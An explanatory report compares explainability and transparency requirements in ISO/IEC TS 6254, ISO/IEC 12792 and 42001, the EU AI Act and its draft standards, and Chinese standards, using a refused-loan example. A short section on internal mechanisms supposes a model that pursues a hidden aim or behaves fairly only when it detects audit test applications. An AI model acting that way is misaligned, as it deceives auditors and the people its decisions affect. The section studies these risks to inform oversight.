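# AI explainability requirements in Chinese, European and ISO/IEC standards, and what they leave out

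## What AI standards are and what they mean by explainability

AI explainability requirements are provisions in laws and technical standards meant to let people understand why an AI system behaves as it does. Three sets of organisations are now writing such requirements into standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards for use worldwide. CEN and CENELEC write them for Europe, and committees under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) write them for China. The texts differ in their legal force, in who an explanation is for and in how it is checked. They also bear on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. An explainability clause could require a developer to find out what a model computes internally and why, or only to give an account that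 its readers can follow.

### Standards and laws

A standard is a technical document that interested parties have agreed on. Experts from companies, universities, consumer groups and public authorities draft it, and a recognised standards body adopts it. It may specify the dimensions of a plug, a way of testing steel or the contents of a risk assessment. Unlike a law, which a legislature passes and authorities can enforce against everyone within its scope, a standard is not binding in itself. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* notes that European standards are voluntary, so there is no legal obligation to apply them. Companies often follow standards anyway, because customers write them into contracts.

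A legislature can make some standards compulsory, as China's has done. Under Article 2 of the Standardization Law, which the company AppInChina publishes in English, mandatory standards must be implemented, while the state only encourages the adoption of recommended ones. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, a guide from a European project that follows standards work in China, equates mandatory national standards with technical regulations as world trade law defines them. Under Chinese law, a voluntary standard also becomes binding on a company that declares it, because companies must disclose which standards they implement, and their products must then meet the technical requirements of those standards.

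Standards in the European Union are voluntary, but complying with some of them brings a legal advantage. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that judges whether people are creditworthy. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail in standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

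### How the bodies fit together

Each country has one member body in ISO, such as DIN for Germany, BSI for the United Kingdom and SAC for China. ISO and IEC handle AI together in a subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Experts from the member countries draft the texts there, and each national body has one vote on them.

DIN and BSI also belong to the European system. CEN and CENELEC have 43 member organisations from 34 countries, including every EU state, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. Each member must adopt every European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. SAC votes in ISO and IEC, as DIN and BSI do, but has no comparable duty to adopt the resulting standards.

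One text can therefore carry several names. The international subcommittee worked with JTC 21 to write ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information that people may need about an AI system. CEN approved it unchanged in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) gave the national bodies until May 2026 to adopt it, and the Slovenian institute's edition carries Slovenian, European and international designations. CEN-CENELEC also adopted ISO/IEC 22989, the field's basic vocabulary, and BSI issues the European version, *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), as a British Standard.

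European standards bodies prefer to build on international standards, but the Commission orders new ones where the international standard does not fit the AI Act. It ordered one for quality management because it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires of providers.

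China writes its own national standards, which carry the prefix GB, through technical committees under SAC. Two of these committees matter most for AI. TC260 is responsible for cybersecurity and has taken on the security of generative AI. SAC/TC 28/SC 42 is the Chinese mirror committee for the international AI subcommittee, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute hosts its secretariat. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), over 100 of its experts take part in the international subcommittee, and some lead working groups there.

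Despite such close contact, the texts differ. The Chinese committee's standard on assessing risk management, GB/T 46347-2025, follows an ISO/IEC document in describing the risk management process, but adds its own risk model with a quantitative method for grading products. For a planned standard on the risks of generative AI, drafters from Alibaba Cloud are borrowing the framework of an ISO/IEC specification that they are also helping to write. They expect to change so much of the technical content that the result will not count even as a modified adoption. A shared vocabulary or framework is therefore weak evidence that two sets of standards require the same thing.

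### The grades of document

The prefix on a document shows how settled its contents are and whether anyone has to follow it. ISO's core publications are International Standards, which contain rules, guidelines or characteristics. A Technical Specification covers work still under technical development, or subjects on which members cannot yet agree on a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use, collects comments and may later turn it into an International Standard. A Technical Report contains only information, such as survey data or an account of the state of the art.

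In Europe, a draft standard carries the prefix prEN. *How are standards drafted*, from SBS, an association that represents small firms in standardisation, describes the next steps as a public enquiry, a revision based on the comments, and a weighted formal vote by the national members. A clause in a prEN can therefore still change or disappear. Publication as a European standard (EN) does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity, because the Commission first reviews a harmonised standard and decides whether to cite it. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas under the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight, and transparency and information for users, but explainability is not a separate area. The Commission expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first of these standards in 2026.

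The prefix of a Chinese standards document shows how binding it is. Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* lists GB for mandatory standards, GB/T for voluntary ones and GB/Z for guiding technical documents. A document can later become more binding. At the December 2025 meetings of the Chinese AI subcommittee, experts reported that GB/Z documents on AI agents might become voluntary or even mandatory standards after a pilot phase.

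| Prefix or name | What it is | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | International Standard | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS | Technical Specification, on matters not yet ripe for a full standard | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR | Technical Report | Information only |
| prEN | Draft European standard | None yet |
| EN | European standard, which national bodies must adopt | Voluntary for companies |
| Harmonised standard | European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law | Voluntary; presumption of conformity after citation in the Official Journal |
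| GB | Mandatory Chinese national standard | Binding |
| GB/T | Recommended Chinese national standard | Voluntary, unless a company declares it or a rule requires it |
| GB/Z | Chinese guiding technical document | Guidance |

ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies transparency information, is a full International Standard. ISO/IEC's main document on explainability, TS 6254, is a Technical Specification, the grade for subjects that are still developing. The specification costs 204 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025), but a public sample of the published text includes all its definitions.

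### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

In that sample, ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability as the property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the ..." for what the system does. An older definition, used by the technology trade association ITI (2022), is the system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. The newer definition focuses on what people understand rather than on what the system outputs.

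Transparency concerns information about the system as a whole, such as its features, performance, limitations, data sources and design choices. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a system as transparent when appropriate information about it "is made available" to the relevant stakeholders, the people and organisations that it affects or that have a part in it. TS 6254 replaces "made available" with "communicated", which appears stricter, since a bank can make a document available on a website that no customer ever visits. TS 6254 also leaves transparency outside the scope of explainability.

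Interpretability is the least settled of the three words. ISO/IEC acknowledges that some specialists use it for what TS 6254 calls explainability, and declines to distinguish the two terms. A proposal on the AI Standards Hub, a British website about AI standards, would define interpretability separately, as how easily a stakeholder can understand a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour and whether it is working as expected. TS 6254 does define a narrower term, intrinsic interpretability, for a model that holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A structure of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does not usually qualify, even if anyone may inspect it.

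A refused loan shows how transparency, interpretability and explainability differ. Suppose a bank scores applicants with a table of points and lends to those who reach 60. One applicant gets 35 points for her income and 30 for her years in the same job, but loses 15 for existing debts, which leaves her with 50. The bank is transparent if it has told her that software scores applications, which data the software uses and how often it errs, though she can't learn from this why she was refused. The model is intrinsically interpretable because a loan officer can read the table and calculate her score by hand. The system is explainable to the applicant if she can learn that she was refused because of her debts, without which she would have scored 65.

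Now suppose the bank replaces the table with a neural network of several million parameters. The bank can publish the same kinds of facts as before, so the system remains transparent, but it is no longer intrinsically interpretable because the officer cannot read the decision off the model. The bank can still explain the refusal by running a second program that changes the applicant's data one item at a time and finds that the refusal becomes an approval when the debts are removed. This is a post-hoc explanation, one built by analysing a model after its training. It gives the applicant something she can act on by showing that the network's output depends on the entry for debts, but it does not show how the network uses that entry to reach its answer.

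### Internal mechanisms and the alignment questions

The missing part is the internal mechanism, which is the computation in a model's weights and activations that produces its behaviour. Weights are parameters that stay fixed after training, and activations are the intermediate values the model calculates for each new input. Two networks could refuse exactly the same people in the bank's records through different mechanisms. One might weigh debts against income, while the other might infer from postcodes and spending that an applicant belongs to a group whose members often defaulted.

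For a points table or a small network, the difference mainly affects fairness and accuracy. It grows when a language model reads the whole file, makes the decision and writes the refusal letter itself. Alignment researchers ask four questions about such a system that a readable letter does not answer.

The reason given for a decision may not be its actual cause. A letter explaining a credit decision may cite the applicant's debts when the computation depended on her postcode. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what really caused the output, and a fluent explanation can have very little of it. TS 6254 allows unfaithful explanations because it accepts as a reason either a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which need only be sufficient grounds for choosing it.

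Another question is whether the model pursues an aim that its outputs do not show. If the bank trained it partly on how few applicants appealed, its aim might have become avoiding appeals, with sound lending as a by-product. Each letter could still look like an ordinary credit judgement.

An auditor might test a bank's model by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the model can distinguish invented applications from real ones, it could treat men and women equally in the test but still discriminate among the bank's customers, and the audit would not detect this.

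The last is whether good behaviour will carry over to new situations, such as a recession, a different country or a version of the system with authority to move money. A model that has learned a general rule against discrimination may behave the same as one that has only learned to avoid the cases of discrimination in its training data, until conditions change. In all four respects, models with the same outputs can have different internal mechanisms, so the content of an explainability requirement matters more here than its name.

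The ISO/IEC, European and Chinese texts treat explainability differently. In the ISO/IEC texts, a system is explainable to a given audience if those people can understand the reasons for its behaviour. In the European texts, explainability is part of what a provider owes to the organisations that use a high-risk system, which must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Chinese approach appears in MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the industry ministry's plan for AI standards, which lists explainability with fairness and ethical review among the governance topics for which committees are to write technical requirements and evaluation methods.

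## The ISO/IEC view that explainability depends on the audience

The bank in the loan example has to explain the same neural network to several people. An engineer who suspects a fault wants to know which part of the system is producing the refusals so that she can change it. A regulator wants to know whether the network treats comparable groups of applicants alike, which no single refusal can show. The applicant wants to know what she could change before she applies again. A chart of the network's internal activity might help the engineer but would baffle the applicant, and a letter about one person's debts would be of little use to the regulator. ISO/IEC wrote TS 6254 to help each of them choose a suitable method, but the document does not prescribe one.

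### Why ISO/IEC leaves the method open

One argument for leaving the choice of method open is that readers differ. Another is that the methods are still developing. ISO/IEC notes in the introduction that industry and academia are exploring new ones, so a method that a committee fixed in 2025 could soon be out of date. Systems also vary, so a technique that ranks the entries on a loan form may not help explain a model that writes text.

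Others have reached similar views. The first task in *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2023), guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, is to select explanations according to the domain, the use case and the impact on the individual. A survey, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), found that existing definitions differ over which aspects of a system an explanation should make understandable, a disagreement that a committee would have to settle before it could require a single method of explanation.

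Because ISO/IEC's definition refers to "a given human audience", nobody can test a system for explainability until someone has named the audience. A provider that names the audience also influences how hard the test is, since an explanation that satisfies data scientists may mean nothing to borrowers. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, reports a proposal for a definition with explicit parameters, which could make parts of explainability measurable. The taxonomy in TS 6254 could serve as a list of such parameters, but its users have to supply the values.

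### From stakeholders to explanation needs

Clause 6 covers the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, data providers, auditors, public authorities and the people a system affects. ISO/IEC begins with the point that an explanation's usefulness depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Developers can modify a system, so they benefit from explanations of its inner workings or the development process. End users, such as loan applicants, gain more from explanations that stress what they can understand and control.

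Several paths often lead from an input to an output, and ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation may cover only those the end user can influence. For example, if an applicant's age, postcode and debts all lowered her score, a letter that mentions only the debts is selective but still names a real influence. ISO/IEC goes further and allows the explanation to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings.

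The same person may need different explanations at different times. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a judge must first decide whether to use an automated bail risk tool, and later wants to know how far to rely on its score in a particular case. In another, a doctor considers overruling a diagnostic tool because its suggestion is unusual. Users may also want explanations to justify their own actions to others, or to learn about the subject itself, as a biologist might when a system's analysis of health data points to a new cause of a disease.

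Clause 7 follows the life cycle of a system from inception to retirement. For development, testing and deployment, the contents list separates work on the explainability component from what explainability contributes to each stage. For example, a bank has to build and test the program that explains its loan refusals, and its engineers can also use explanations to find faults in the lending model before release.

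Clause 8 classifies explanation needs and the methods that might meet them. According to the contents list, it classifies needs by factors including the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. An explanation can be numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive. The clause also covers technical constraints, such as how generic a method is and what display it requires.

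Scope is the most clearly defined of these properties in the published definitions. A local explanation describes how a model determined a single prediction, and a global one describes how it determines predictions in general. The table applies this part of the taxonomy to the bank. Its entries are illustrative and not from ISO/IEC.

| Reader | Question | Scope | Possible form | Possible method |
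|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which component matters most? | Global | Numeric | Remove a component and measure the effect |
| Regulator | Does the system treat groups alike? | Global | Structured, such as a set of rules | Train a simple model to imitate the system |
| Loan officer | Should I overrule this refusal? | Local | Visual, such as a bar chart | Divide the score among the inputs |
| Applicant | What could I change? | Local | Textual | Search for a change that reverses the refusal |

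### The families of methods

Clause 9 takes up about half of the main text. Its headings divide the methods into empirical analysis, post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, and architecture- and task-driven methods. It ends with a short part on explaining data. The bank examples for each type of method are again illustrations.

Empirical analysis includes error analysis, special datasets and ablation, which means removing part of a system and measuring what changes. Suppose the bank's system has a component that reads applicants' covering letters. Engineers switch it off and rerun 10,000 old applications whose outcomes they know. Overall accuracy drops only from 88% to 86%, but for self-employed applicants it drops from 85% to 70%, so the component seems to matter most for people without a regular payslip. The test does not show what information the component uses from the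 letters, and accuracy may have dropped partly because the rest of the system never learned to work without it.

Post-hoc methods analyse a finished model, and ISO/IEC divides them into local and global ones. The document's list of abbreviations includes the contrastive explanations method, which looks for what must be present in an input, and what must be absent, for the model to reach its result. Another common local technique divides a result among the inputs. Say the network gives 70 points to a reference applicant with average debts and income, and 40 to the woman it refused. With her debts and the average income, the score is 55. With her income and the average debts, it is 65. Her debts therefore cost 15 points if the analyst changes them first (from 70 to 55), but 25 if she changes them after the income (from 65 to 40). The method averages over both orders:

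- Debts: ½ × [(55 − 70) + (40 − 65)] = −20
- Income: ½ × [(65 − 70) + (40 − 55)] = −10

These numbers, known as Shapley values, add up to the full 30-point difference. Comparison with a different reference applicant could produce different values for the same refusal.

For a global post-hoc explanation, the bank could train a small decision tree to imitate the network on 10,000 past applications. The tree might refuse everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, except people with ten years in the same job, and it might agree with the network in 9,300 cases. A regulator can read that rule in seconds, but it differs from the network in the other 700 cases. The close match, which ISO/IEC calls behavioural accuracy, also does not prove that the network follows the same rule.

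With an inherently interpretable model, such as the points table, the bank needs no second program. The table itself determines the decision, so a loan officer who reads it gets a faithful explanation. However, a short table may miss patterns that a network would find. ISO/IEC's headings for these models are legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge.

Architecture- and task-driven methods include multi-step processing and two uses of rationales, which the contents list calls rationale-based processing and rationale generation as auxiliary output. A bank could have one model select the relevant sentences in a loan file and a second model decide from those sentences alone. The selected sentences would then include everything the second model relied on, although the first model could still influence the decision by leaving sentences out. The bank could instead have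 a single language model make the decision and write a paragraph of reasons, but this design does not ensure that the paragraph matches the computation behind the decision.

TS 6254 ends with an informative annex on concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 draft, its subheadings cover cognitive biases such as confirmation bias and over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and communication problems such as information overload (ISO/IEC, 2025). Persuasion is a particular hazard for an audience-centred approach. A bank that judges its letters by whether applicants find them clear and satisfying may end up favouring convincing letters over correct ones. None of the subheadings mentions explanations that identify the wrong cause, and the definitions do not exclude them.

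### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC defines an explanation through three terms. A system's decision process is the set of steps and criteria it uses to analyse an input and choose among candidate decisions. A cause is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision, such as a factor's value or the presence of a step in the process. A rationale is the information, or analysis of it, on which the system makes decisions. For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes as having affected the process.

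A justification is information or analysis "sufficient to choose a given decision" among the possible outcomes. It identifies relevant causes without assuming which causes affected the process. An explanation is a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand. All three definitions have the same wording in the March 2025 draft and the published edition.

Suppose the bank's written policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. The bank trained its network on past decisions under that policy. Many of the people over the limit lived in a few poor districts, so the network learned to rely heavily on postcodes. It refuses some people because of their debts, mostly those new in their jobs. It refuses a woman who has worked for the same employer for 12 years and whose debts are 45% of her income. The bank writes that it refused her because her debts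 are over the limit.

Analysts then rerun her application and find that the letter is wrong about what caused the network's decision. The network still rejects the application when they lower only her debts, to 10% of her income, but approves it when they restore the debts and change only the postcode.

The letter can still count as an explanation. Under the bank's policy, debts of 45% are sufficient grounds for a refusal, and the applicant can understand that reason. Debts are also a cause in ISO/IEC's sense, because they can lead to a refusal and do so in other cases. If an auditor proves that the debts made no difference in this case, that shows the letter does not express a rationale, but the bank can reply that it expresses a justification. The applicant may then pay off her loans, apply again from the same address and be refused again.

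The result depends on whose criteria decide what is "sufficient", which the definition doesn't specify. If ISO/IEC had tied sufficiency to the system's own criteria, the letter would fail, because the network approves the same application with a different postcode. The letter would also fail under the older definition that ITI took from an ISO standard in 2022, which refers to the important factors "influencing" the results. ITI added that explaining a decision should mean answering why the system made it, without arguing that it was the best one. A justification comes closer to making that argument, because it gives grounds on which someone could have made the decision.

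There are good reasons to accept justifications. An appeal court can check whether a judge's written grounds support the ruling without knowing what first swayed the judge. The bank's letter likewise gives the applicant a rule she can check and dispute. For some models, nobody may be able to supply a reliable rationale, but a justification at least commits the bank to a stated standard.

But a justification that makes no assumption about causes cannot achieve two of the three objectives that ISO/IEC gives as examples: identifying the causes of an incorrect decision and ensuring that a decision "was taken for the right reasons". It can achieve the third, which is to strengthen confidence in the system, and in the bank's case that confidence would be misplaced. Labelling each explanation as a rationale or a justification would remove much of the danger, but the definition of an explanation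 does not require such a label.

ISO/IEC splits "black box" into two terms, "closed box" and "opaque box". A closed box is a system or model from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, so people cannot follow its criteria even if they can inspect it. For example, a points table behind a web form is only a closed box, because people could follow its criteria if they were allowed to see them. A neural network whose weights are all published is only an opaque box, because anyone can inspect it.

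The distinction affects which methods are available and what disclosure can achieve. An outsider can calculate Shapley values for a closed box by submitting many inputs, but cannot remove a layer from the network inside it. A provider that discloses its weights opens the box but does not make it less opaque, because ISO/IEC does not usually regard a structure of millions of parameters as intelligible.

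### Information to disclose under ISO/IEC 12792

Transparency, which TS 6254 leaves out, is the subject of ISO/IEC 12792. The edition that CEN-CENELEC adopted sorts the information that an organisation might disclose into a taxonomy with four levels:

- **Context:** the system's social and environmental setting, including labour practices and consumer needs.
- **System:** its intended purposes, limitations, performance, and recommended and precluded uses.
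- **Model:** its internal functioning, described through components and algorithmic processes. The headings include the type of technology, the features extracted from the input and the procedure for building the model.
- **Dataset:** the origin, properties, biases and preparation of the data.

The levels are modular because several organisations may contribute to one system. Suppose the bank builds its loan assistant on an openly released general-purpose model. It can write its own system-level documentation, refer to the developer's documentation for the underlying model and add a model-level section for any custom model of its own. It can leave out the developer's list of recommended uses if they are unrelated to loans. The bank's account of the underlying model will be only as informative as the developer's.

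As with explainability, the appropriate amount of transparency depends on the case. The standard describes its elements as "useful to consider in at least some cases". For example, disclosing source code is inappropriate if the code is proprietary, and revealing data labellers' earnings may conflict with their privacy. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each element before deciding how much transparency it needs. The committee added a separate clause on these constraints late in the process, as no such clause appears in the contents list of the 2024 draft that the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2024) issued for comment.

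ISO/IEC 12792 is a full International Standard, but its scope and overview clauses do not require anyone to disclose anything. One of its stated aims is to serve as a basis for standards in particular industries or regions, which could include items from its taxonomy as requirements.

### Requirements and guidance in ISO/IEC 42001

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. TS 6254 is guidance. Its scope clause covers descriptions of methods and advice on when they apply, and its introduction gives a non-exhaustive list of approaches that stakeholders can use to comply with regulations. National adoption does not make it stricter. The American committee INCITS (2026) adopted the text unchanged, still as a Technical Specification, and DIN's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025), classes it as a "pre-standard".

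ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and organisations can seek certification to it. It covers the management system through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), is identical to the international text. Annex A lists controls (measures for managing risk), worded with "shall". Annex B gives guidance on each control, mostly worded with "should" and "can". Both annexes are labelled "normative", so the label alone does not show that a passage is a requirement.

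| Control | What the organisation "shall" do | Examples from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Determine what users, partners, authorities and other interested parties need, and provide it in the appropriate form | System architecture, design choices, test records |
| A.8.2 Information for users | Determine and provide the necessary information | Purpose, accuracy, how and when to override the system |
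| A.8.3 External reporting | Provide a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts | Reports of unfairness |
| A.8.4 Incidents | Determine and document a plan for telling users about incidents | Deadlines, and which authorities to notify |
| A.8.5 Information for interested parties | Determine and document its obligations to report information | Risks, impact assessments, logs |

These controls also depend on the audience, because the organisation decides what each group needs. The guidance calls it critical that users can understand how a system works, and recommends that the organisation document its criteria for choosing what to tell them. Its long list of possible information for users includes contact details, maintenance and the computing resources the system needs, but not the reasons for an individual decision.

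An organisation can also exclude a control. After assessing its risks, it determines which controls it needs, compares them with Annex A and writes a statement of applicability, which must justify each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify an exclusion on the grounds that the control is unnecessary according to the risk assessment, or that no law or other external requirement calls for it. The organisation does not have to justify departing from the guidance in Annex B.

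Explainability has a weaker position than documentation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text lists it as one of nine example objectives for the responsible use of AI, from which an organisation may choose. The guidance on data management mentions the ability to explain how a system uses data to determine its output, but only "if the system requires transparency and explainability". The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) also includes lack of transparency and explainability among the risk sources in Annex C, which is informative. An organisation can respond to that risk without explaining the system, and a lack of explainability can call for different safeguards, according to the standard's introduction.

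ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes AI users from AI subjects. If the bank's loan officers are the users, the control on user information may not cover the refused applicant. The bank could conform to the standard by documenting its system, informing its staff and giving applicants a way to complain, without telling them why it refused them, unless a law or contract required it to.

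## The European view that users must be able to interpret outputs

The EU's AI Act sets out in law who needs to understand an AI system, whereas ISO/IEC lets each organisation decide. The Act mainly has in view the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system under its own authority. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, quotes the central rule in Article 13, which requires a system's operation to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

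Suppose the bank in the loan example buys its neural network from a software vendor. The vendor is then the provider and the bank is the deployer. The vendor has to give the bank what its loan officers need to interpret the network's scores. The refused applicant is neither, and the Act deals with her in a separate article.

### Why the law protects people through the deployer

A credit score does harm only when someone acts on it, and that person is well placed to prevent the harm. Suppose the network gives an applicant 40 points. The officer's screen shows that the bank normally requires 60 and that about one in five people with a score of 40 defaulted in the vendor's tests. It also shows that the network misjudged 8% of applicants overall, but 30% of those who had moved to the country within the past two years. This applicant arrived last year, so the officer has a reason to set the score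 aside and read the file herself.

A perfect account of the network's internal calculation might not have given her that reason, because an error rate is a fact about many past cases and nobody can work it out from the computation in one of them. Similarly, doctors can use a blood test well without knowing its chemistry, as long as they know the normal range, how often the test gives false alarms and when to repeat it.

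The same reasoning supports leaving the technique open, as ISO/IEC does. If the law requires a result, the provider has to find a method that works, and an authority can check the result by giving officers test files and seeing whether they read the scores correctly.

This protects people only if the officer understands the output, is willing to doubt it, and has the time and authority to overrule it. An officer who handles 80 files a day may never use her right to override it. People also tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which is known as automation bias.

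A harder problem arises when the screen shows the wrong cause, as the bank's letter did when it cited debts instead of the postcode. The officer may understand the screen, check the debts, find them high and approve the refusal. Nothing in that one file would make her suspicious. She can catch only the errors she can recognise from the information she has, so the value of her oversight depends on what the law and the standards require the vendor to tell her.

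### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Article 13 requires the provider to build the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. VDE lists the main contents of these instructions: the provider's identity, the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, any changes planned in advance, the measures for human oversight, the hardware and maintenance the system needs, and how it keeps logs.

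Explanation is a small part of this list. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, but a provider whose system has no such capabilities has nothing to describe. A separate item requires information that enables deployers to interpret the output, also where applicable.

Since the Act lists the two items separately, interpreting an output probably requires less than explaining it. On a narrow reading, the loan officer can interpret a score of 40 if she knows what risk it stands for and when it is unreliable. On a broad reading, she also needs to know what produced it. VDE leans towards the broad reading, since it describes explainability as supporting transparency by making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but even then, the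 design requirement in Article 13 would oblige the provider to supply the reasons for a system's outputs if officers could not use the system appropriately without them.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risks. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

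- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The Act mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help an overseer, but it does not name any or set a standard for their accuracy. A vendor could supply Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs, or argue that error rates and training are enough for this use.

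Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation that the provider prepares for authorities and assessment bodies, requires more detail about the system itself. The documentation must cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs. These items mostly describe what the engineers intended and built. A provider can truthfully write that it designed a network to predict loan defaults without knowing that the network does so largely from postcodes.

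### The affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives the refused applicant her own right to obtain from the bank a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must also have legal effects on her, or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

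This explanation is of the bank's decision, which may differ from the network's output. Suppose the officer saw the score of 40, read the file and refused the loan. The bank could explain that she reviewed the file because of the score and refused the loan because the applicant's debts exceeded the bank's limit. If the debts were her reason, the explanation is true, even if the network based the score on the postcode. If she accepted the score and cited the debts afterwards, the letter is a justification in ISO/IEC's sense, and the applicant has little way of finding out.

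The bank also depends on the vendor. If the instructions for use contain only error rates and the meaning of each score, the bank can tell the applicant that she scored 40 and needed 60, but not what lowered her score. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision, although the provider usually has the technical knowledge. The Act does not specify how much a deployer must find out for its explanation to count as meaningful.

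Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not grant the same right. For automated decisions, VDE cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which may entitle people to understandable information on how their personal data was used in a specific decision.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployer | How to interpret and use the output |
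| Article 14 | People who oversee the system | How to monitor, doubt and override it |
| Article 86 | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Annex IV | Authorities and assessment bodies | General logic, design choices and oversight measures |

### What the Commission asked the standards bodies to write

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, in request M/593. According to *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, by the law firm CMS, the Commission wanted design and development solutions that let users understand a system's output and use it appropriately, along with instructions covering capabilities, limitations and maintenance.

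A second request, M/613, followed in June 2025 to match the final law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed and replaced the first request, although iTeh Standards' catalogue page *M/613* labels the new one an amendment. The decision gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025, about ten weeks, to finish drafting.

The request's brief passage on transparency requires the standards to set specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 13". The passage on human oversight uses the same wording for Article 14. The general part of the request refers readers to the human oversight passage for sector-specific oversight requirements, but that passage contains none.

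The Commission asked for more on accuracy than on interpretation. Providers must select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics, and the standards must, where justified, establish suitable metrics for particular kinds of system. The request includes no such requirement for metrics of how well a deployer can interpret an output. However, a general clause requires all the standards to include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". This clause should cover interpretation, and a standard that only required providers to make outputs "understandable" would probably not meet it.

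The European Commission also left the choice of technique open, for reasons similar to those behind the Act. Standards must offer a range of technical solutions that manufacturers can assess against the intended purpose of their systems. They must also take account of the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice in the field, not necessarily including experimental research. A committee can therefore meet the request with established post-hoc methods, or with well-tested instructions and training, without covering newer ways of examining models.

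The Commission's request covers specifications on Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 86. The drafters only have to take the relevant provisions of Chapter IX, which includes Article 86, "into account". They could do so by making sure the vendor's instructions contain what the bank needs to answer an applicant. But the Commission did not order a standard for the answer itself, so a bank that follows every European AI standard will still have to judge on its own whether its letter meets Article 86.

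Technical documentation has no separate standard either. Under the request, CEN and CENELEC are to cover Article 11, which Annex IV details, in the other standards, especially EN 18286 on quality management.

### The drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight

The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC is answering the requests on logging, transparency and human oversight in a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229. Its part numbers have changed, so older commentary can be misleading. Part 1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the Serbian standards institute ISS, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, as DIN listed it in 2025. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) had a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. The committee has since given logging, transparency and human oversight a part each,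 and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 under its current title, Transparency. In August 2026, DIN opened projects for two new parts, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness.

| Part | Subject | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft; German edition for comment planned for January 2027 |
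| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | National drafts from 30 July 2026; German comments closed on 7 October |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project opened in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project opened in August 2026 |

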